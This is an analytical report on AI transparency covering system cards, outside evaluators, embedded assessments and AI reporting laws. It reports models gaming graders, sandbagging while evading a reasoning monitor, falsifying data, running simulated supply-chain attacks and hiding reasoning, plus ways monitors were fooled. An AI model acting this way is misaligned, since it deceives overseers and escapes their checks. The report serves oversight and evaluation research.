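One project examined reported scores and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. The figure for missing settings is somewhat better on the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, where 78% of 134,652 scores lack at least one item about the setup.

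Most of these are ordinary benchmark scores, so the 96.5% figure is not an estimate of how many safety results are uncheckable. The missing settings still seem to matter, since different organisations can get quite different scores for the same model on the same test.

No leading developer appears to have announced that it follows STREAM or EvalCards. The main advantage of Evaluation Cards is that it can cover a company's models without the company's cooperation, but the software can't recover unpublished settings. The industry has accepted some of these ideas in principle. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest American developers, recommends in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on benchmark tests include one example question, with dangerous details removed. It also recommends describing the expertise of any people who took part.

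GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that companies test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Shared benchmarks could show, for example, whether Anthropic's safeguards became more accurate in September or just less strict.

### Rankings of whole companies

Some organisations grade companies instead of individual claims. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, worth one point each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

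Part of the sharp fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones harder, and scored some companies, including xAI and Midjourney, for the first time. Seven of the companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the Stanford team wrote the other six, including Anthropic's. The index also covers topics such as training data and computing power, so IBM's high score doesn't mean that it tests for biological weapons more thoroughly than Anthropic does.

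The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concentrates more on danger. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, has an independent panel grade nine companies in six areas, and openly aims to press them through their reputations. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the same three had 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. The pressure hadn't improved their overall scores, though the panel may also have expected more of them as their models became more capable. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment, which the institute attributed to broader testing and work with a variety of outside testers.

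A third project, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), used language models to check the public documentation of 50 models for 23 kinds of information, with extra weight for safety. The whole check cost less than $3. The largest gap was in tests for deception. The project also found 947 different section names in the documents it studied, including 97 for information about how to use a model, so even finding the right passage can be difficult.

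The three projects rated xAI very differently. It had one of the best scores in the Atlas, about 80%, but tied for last in the transparency index and got an F in the 2026 safety index. The projects graded different things. The transparency index covered Grok 3, the Atlas covered a later model with fuller documentation, and the safety panel judged the company's conduct as well as its documents. Software can check whether a document has a section on dangerous abilities much more easily than it can judge whether the tests in that section were any good.

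### Late and missing reports

Some companies have released models before publishing a report, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, explaining that the release was experimental. A short card followed in April, and the version that Reed and colleagues graded dates from June 27. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it wouldn't publish a system card because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. An xAI adviser said at the time that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results.

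Google's explanation was weak, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one once they have access. OpenAI's was better, because a developer may not need a full assessment for a model that is clearly weaker than one it has already tested. But the developer should publish enough to show this, which would take a page or two.

The largest developers now usually publish a system card on release day, but it may not cover every version they sell. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it sold Thinking and Pro versions but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post from that month, argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and cyberattacks. As far as its authors knew, OpenAI hadn't run any safety tests on Pro. They traced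 the practice back at least to o3-pro, in 2025.

In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI explained why it didn't repeat the tests on the Pro version. Pro was the Thinking model with a setting that lets it make several parallel attempts at a problem, so OpenAI considered the Thinking results "strong proxies" for Pro's.

This is reasonable for some tests, such as how the model responds to a harmful request, but much less convincing for capability thresholds. In the earlier example, the model solves 12% of tasks and the threshold is 20%. If attempts are independent and the model can tell when one has worked, its success rate rises to about 23% with two attempts and 64% with eight. Real attempts are less independent, and a model often can't recognise its own best answer, so the true gain would be smaller. OpenAI could have measured the gain on a few of the most important tests. It did use a demanding setting,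 with up to 64 helper agents, in one of its expert-led cyber assessments of Astra.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

Leading Chinese developers generally publish less about dangerous abilities than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai a score of 1.12, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 0.98, and found major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment. But two American companies, xAI and Meta, scored about the same, at 1.17 and 1.10. By summer 2026, the institute was giving failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and Europe's Mistral, with Mistral last. Nationality alone doesn't explain these differences, because the large gap is between the three leading American developers and everyone else.

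Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, and the documentation for open-weight models is often poor. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections of model cards frequently consist of general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". Developers rarely explain how they tested the model, what went wrong or what sort of attack would defeat its safeguards. The safety information in a card depends more on who made the model than on how popular it is. Developers also often don't say whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, so users can't tell where its safety behavior came from.

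Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their own form for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, using what the company had published. They found scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding, but had to leave the sections on safety and outside assessment empty. A small model without assistant training probably needs less testing, so this isn't a fair measure of Alibaba's best work. For OLMo 2, an American open model, they found a safety score but no outside assessment.

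Outsiders can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, which partly makes up for a missing report. But they can do this only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Open-weight developers therefore have more reason than other developers to publish their evidence before release.

### Why would a company publish bad news?

One economic theory of disclosure predicts that companies will publish even unflattering results. Suppose four developers have tested their models and found risks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 on some scale. If they all stay silent, readers assume each has the average risk, 25. The developer with 10 therefore gains by publishing, which raises the average of the other three to 30. The developer with 20 then gains by publishing, followed by the one with 30, and readers can work out that the last silent developer has the worst result.

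This works only if readers know that every developer has a result. Suppose four more developers never ran the test, their models have an average risk of 25, and readers can't tell who tested. The developers with results of 10 and 20 still publish. The average risk among the six that don't publish is then about 28, so the developers with 30 and 40 both look safer if they withhold their results.

A single report can also leave out results. If a developer ran ten tests and published eight, readers can't tell that two are missing. McCaslin and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a company publishes results only for a model with its safeguards in place. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be if someone got past them. They also point to Merck, which for five years obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. If AI developers announced their tests in advance, readers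 could see which results were missing.

The consequences of a bad result can also discourage a company from looking for one. Suppose a developer expects a 30% chance that a test will force a delay costing $100 million, and a 70% chance that a good result will bring in $10 million of extra business. On average, the developer would lose $23 million by running the test. A company interested only in next year's profit would skip the test, or run it with poor elicitation.

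Frontier safety frameworks discourage developers from skipping tests by telling them to apply stronger safeguards when they can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. Skipping a test then has the same consequence as failing it. But this works only if someone can tell whether the testing was good enough, which is hard without details of the threshold and how the model's capabilities were elicited. New laws that require some reports also change developers' incentives. Developers have their own reasons to test as well, because an undetected problem can hurt them more than a delay, as OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face incident.

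### Reassurance or a record?

Companies sometimes publish results that don't suit them, as OpenAI did in its card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose to questions about dangerous knowledge, and to hide this from a monitor that was reading its reasoning. The monitor caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a coding test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

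OpenAI also published unwelcome findings from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute told Astra to follow a rule about what its written reasoning could contain, the model complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with that much control could keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. OpenAI included the institute's caveats that it had limited time and couldn't finish the tests in which the model acts on its own.

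These findings weaken OpenAI's other claims. The conclusion that Astra is below the High threshold for self-improvement assumes that the model was trying to fix the 41 bugs. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra deliberately underperforms without being told to, but it had just shown that it probably wouldn't notice if Astra did.

A finding of Critical cyber ability can also serve as advertising for a powerful model. The disclosure that Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect is better evidence of candour, because it seems unlikely to attract customers. OpenAI also put it in the short summary it published on release day, where busy readers would see it. Still, OpenAI had already decided that Astra was safe to release, and could present the bad news alongside better alignment results and new monitoring. It has published no comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it cancelled.

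Critics think that system cards mainly reassure people. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that readers should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Otherwise they get "a summary of institutional judgement". The criticism applies to the most important decision about Astra, because the public has only a summary of the internal report that OpenAI's leaders read before judging the safeguards sufficient. Readers therefore have to take that judgement largely on trust. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which could make such reliance on trust more common.

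Publishing a claim lets other people dispute it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its system card disclosed a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people build leading language models, without users being able to see when this was happening. A reader quoted the passage on the forum Hacker News the same day. Anthropic revised the card on June 11. According to its list of changes, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with one that passes such requests to an Opus model, in line with Fable 5's other safeguards. The timing suggests that public criticism contributed to the change, though Anthropic may have had other reasons. Without the card, users might never have found out about the original safeguard, because it was designed to be invisible.

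The reply is less persuasive when nobody else can repeat the test. Outsiders will never get the 41 bugs from OpenAI's private research, so they can't check Astra's score. But OpenAI could publish the threshold for that test without revealing anything about the bugs, and readers could then see how close Astra came to it.

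## What do outside evaluators add, and on what terms do they work?

Developers let a few outside organisations test models before release or read unpublished documents, so that these organisations can check claims other readers must take on trust. METR measures how much difficult work a model can do by itself and whether people could lose control of it. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue another goal. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies how models behave and builds software for analysing what AI agents do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department.

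### What can outsiders supply?

A developer's own testers work for a company that wants to launch the model. Outsiders have less to gain from the launch and are less likely to share the company's assumptions. Some also know more about a subject than the developer does. SecureBio, for example, used a harder virology test format and found progress that OpenAI's easier one had hidden. A government body can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a company may be unable to obtain legally, but the government body may then be unable to explain its findings in public.

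Outsiders can also check a developer's reasoning without repeating its tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company did this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Few organisations have the equipment to train such a model to attack as effectively as possible, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its own attempt. Over several weeks it showed them results and details of the training, and their advice changed the final experiment. OpenAI published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could judge the disagreements.

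### Three tests of OpenAI's models

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it put exploits in its draft submissions to learn about the hidden grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's result depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat.

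| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own results. METR's explanation of why the headline number was unreliable is probably more useful than its verdict. OpenAI later made Sol generally available.

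METR also found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. The cheating was easy to see, and OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents, so METR thought the company would probably notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

GPT-6 Astra came out ten weeks later and did misbehave much less. Apollo Research tested a near-final version in six artificial environments. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days with the model and could see its written reasoning on two. Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

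Even if Astra had falsified labels only in the roughly half of runs where it didn't mention a test, its rate in those runs would have been only about 0.3%. But a model can recognise a test without writing so, and Apollo couldn't easily have measured that in three days, so there was reason for caution despite the large improvement. OpenAI included a section on Apollo's work in the system card and released the model.

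*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI checked before the release whether Astra would attack targets outside its assigned test, as OpenAI's models had in the Hugging Face incident. AISI used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so Astra's actions had no effect on real systems. The testers turned off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks so they could see what the model would attempt.

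Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra attacked the supply chain, meaning software that other people's systems depend on, in 29.2% of the simulations. It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5.

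OpenAI's test with planted flags had given the opposite ranking. Both results can be right, because a model that leaves two planted services alone might still attack a software project elsewhere. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought this kind of misbehaviour had almost disappeared.

OpenAI mentioned AISI's finding in the system card and went ahead with the launch. It also strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, including those a misaligned model might take on its own, and isolated its internal models more strictly. OpenAI had begun extending its monitoring on August 7, so AISI's result can't explain all of these measures. AISI published its own account on September 28, more than three weeks after the release.

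Outside evaluators have agreed with OpenAI about Astra's hacking ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while Sol solved 34. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder test that AISI built, called Zero Energy. It simulates a company network whose design security specialists had reviewed, with no way in left deliberately. Both models breached the network with their safeguards off. This result usefully supports OpenAI's Critical designation, because the company's own published evidence came mainly from one browser and one operating system. AISI published it in December, when both models were already on sale.

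### The terms of a test

Apollo had three days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was too little time to reach a firm conclusion. SecureBio had two and a half weeks, enough to report weak refusals and retest the corrected version. More time helps most when a tester needs to explain a surprising result.

Testers also need the right version of the model. For Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint comes too late to catch some dangers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was not tied to the release schedule, and developers shared their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning for it.

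OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the result. Some assessors refuse payment. METR takes none for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access and free model use from developers. These can be valuable, since the computing for a single large investigation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

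Developers keep the most control over whether evaluators can publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR evaluated Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, with an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

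A developer may also want time to repair a flaw before anyone describes it publicly. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI made this one of its principles for assessors in September. A short delay protects users, but it needs a deadline, or the developer could postpone an embarrassing report by never finishing the repair.

### Why answers alone aren't enough

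Many outside tests have been "black-box", meaning the tester can send a model prompts and read its responses but can't look inside it. The main objection in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves on one in 10,000 typical prompts. An auditor who tries 1,000 of them has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem, and would need to try about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If the failure requires a particular odd phrase, random sampling may never find it.

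With "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal calculations, an auditor can work out how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to search for failures. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Neither method is certain to find everything, but both are much more efficient than guessing prompts.

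When a request fails, black-box testers can't tell whether the model refused it or a classifier blocked it. SecureBio could find the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI supplied a version without biological classifiers. If a developer knows which questions the auditor will ask, it can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault.

Some of the most important evidence is outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, source code, internal test results and other information about how a company built and uses a model. An auditor needs this information to find out, for example, whether a low score came from poor elicitation. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by letting auditors run their analyses on company computers without copying the weights.

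### Working inside the developer

An embedded assessment goes further by giving outsiders employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies a METR pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first at a leading AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, that a bug left helper agents unmonitored, and that basic tricks for fooling the monitors were extremely effective. Someone with access only to a finished model could hardly have found the first two problems.

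The second assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Model use cost about $400,000. They learned that a main motive of the models had been to understand how the scoring system worked. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, which limited how much of OpenAI's account they could check.

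In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman responded on September 12 by promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

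| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training and alignment | A team of researchers using Goodfire's own software |
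| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, with a later test of monitoring agreed in outline |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI |

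Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Testing these claims is a better basis for an assessment than a general review, because each could turn out to be false. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work and cites a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion.

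Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the restrictions on its work as essential to the agreement.

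Transluce's terms are stricter in one way. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It must also let OpenAI review the report before publication and request redactions. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group of overseers will be able to compare it with the published version.

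The same committee handles disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company, then to executives and the committee. It can also go directly to the committee. The members oversee OpenAI's safety work, so they are better judges than the staff whose work Transluce is examining, but they are still part of OpenAI's governance. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious problems to a government body if everything else has failed.

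OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules include disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict what assessors can do for a time afterwards. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot, but OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and workspace.

### Is this what Altman promised?

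Transluce says its access in its pilot is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Critics have focused on whether assessors can talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

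OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can seek formal statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally.

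Companies have good reasons not to open all of Slack to outside evaluators, since it probably contains customers' secrets and private remarks about colleagues. METR may not need it to study one training run. Access matters more for Apollo's claim about internal use, because a message from a puzzled engineer could be the only record of an incident that the monitors missed. Letting evaluators search only the relevant channels might be a reasonable compromise.

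Raila's point about standards is only partly convincing. In September, Charnock and colleagues recommended that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, get anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI didn't have to accept those proposals, but Altman had already promised, in substance, to give evaluators the same access as those employees. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the pilots as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to do, and to conclude that they don't meet the September pledge.

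Anthropic's promise is stronger than OpenAI's on duration, because Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. But its March pilot was smaller than OpenAI's present programme, and Anthropic heavily redacted METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Whether Anthropic does better than OpenAI will depend on the same details, such as what assessors can publish and which staff they can question. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds another condition, that the findings must influence decisions about developing models.

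### The dismissed researchers

The argument about access became more bitter in October, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in a dispute over information they had allegedly shared with METR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

A company has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff tell outsiders, including those it has invited in. A contact person is there to pass on information but doesn't automatically have permission to share all of it. METR itself thinks it very reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets. Few companies would share sensitive systems if any employee could decide to release more information.

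The three researchers later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced the pilots, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. This criticism of OpenAI's policy could be correct even if one of them had broken a confidentiality rule, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed them for supporting outside scrutiny. To settle that, someone would need to compare what they shared with what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and find out how the company had treated similar breaches by people in other jobs.

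*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by someone who helps AI whistleblowers, presents the dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. Whichever side is right, an employee who knows about a problem may be reluctant to tell an assessor if a colleague lost a job over a similar conversation. OpenAI also requires assessors to report approaches from unapproved staff, which makes a discreet warning harder.

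### Can an evaluator who needs access be independent?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that AEF-1 ensures evaluators' independence. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for independent testing, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In a hypothetical example, the co-founder of an AI company leaves to start an evaluation group, funded by the charity of a relative who also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the company offers the evaluator a much better-paid job.

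Better rules could prevent most of these problems, but it is harder to keep an evaluator from worrying that a developer won't invite it back after a harsh report. METR and Transluce can refuse a developer's money, but they can't study its unreleased models without its consent. AISI is publicly funded but still relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

There is some reason for optimism, because Apollo and METR have evidently been willing to disappoint developers and did not lose all future access. Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and received a version of Claude Opus 4.6, for which it declined to give a formal assessment. METR reported publicly that Sol had cheated, and Apollo refused to treat Astra's good scores as reassuring. OpenAI then chose both evaluators for its pilots.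 But there would be little public evidence if an evaluator softened a report or a developer quietly stopped inviting an evaluator. For instance, Apollo's list of assessments contains no Anthropic model after Opus 4.6, which could as easily be Apollo's choice as Anthropic's.

An honest evaluator can also reach a misleading conclusion if the developer chooses what to inspect. Suppose a company has ten internal systems, two of which have serious faults, and lets an evaluator inspect five. If the company knows about the faults and picks five sound systems, the evaluator will find nothing wrong and can truthfully report that. If the evaluator picks five at random, the chance of including at least one faulty system is about 78%. The company's choice does less harm if it doesn't know where the faults are, but readers can't tell whether it knew.

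Outside evaluators can therefore interpret evidence independently while depending on the developer for which evidence they get. A serious problem they report deserves a lot of weight, because they had little reason to invent it and the developer had a chance to correct mistakes. When they report no problem, readers need to know what the evaluators asked to see and what the developer refused. Evaluators can test public models without the developer's involvement, as METR did with DeepSeek's, but only after release. Laws could also give auditors a right of entry, as bank examiners have, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Until then, one of the most useful parts of Transluce's report may be its promised list of the requests OpenAI approved and declined.

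## What must developers report by law, and what can regulators do with it?

Outside evaluators need a developer's consent, but regulators can demand some information without it. The European Union and California already require leading developers to report on the dangers of their models. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's does so in stages from the same day. Under all four laws, a developer can release a model without waiting for approval of its test results.

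### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will qualify. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

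The EU AI Act gives little detail about how to meet its requirements, so most developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, and the Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information.

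Under the safety and security chapter, a developer writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, with sample inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what would make that judgement wrong, and how it decided to go ahead. This explanation is probably the most useful part of the report, because system cards often leave it out. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, didn't give the threshold for its debugging test or much of the reasoning behind the result.

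A developer should give the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, normally without redactions. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the detailed evidence. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

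Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could ask for information but couldn't punish a refusal. It can now demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

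The EU has postponed its separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not these powers.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals only with catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would not have met this definition.

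A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that includes this information counts as the report. Smaller developers of covered models have to publish only basic facts, such as the intended uses.

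These rules should prevent some of the late reports of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card because the release was "experimental", but SB 53 makes an exception only when a developer shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A public release would probably not qualify for that exception.

SB 53 has other gaps. It requires a new transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. OpenAI could still argue that GPT-5.4 Pro, which it sold without a separate card, was the Thinking model with a different setting. The law also requires a report only when outsiders get to use the model, so OpenAI doesn't have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled.

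The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same framework and transparency report as California does, but developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. They also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law creates an office, funded by large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write further reporting rules, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York could therefore require more detailed reports without passing another law.

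Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of public documents, though the developer can ban copying or note-taking.

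The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with a summary. It can first remove trade secrets and dangerous details, and state officials also get a redacted copy. Anthropic already has a third party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. Illinois will require a similar check of every large developer, but an auditor can still conclude that a company faithfully followed a procedure that was itself bad.

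### One release under all four laws

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue releases a new model in March 2028, when all these rules will be in force. The company used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train the model, has signed the EU's code, and sells the model in Europe and all three states.

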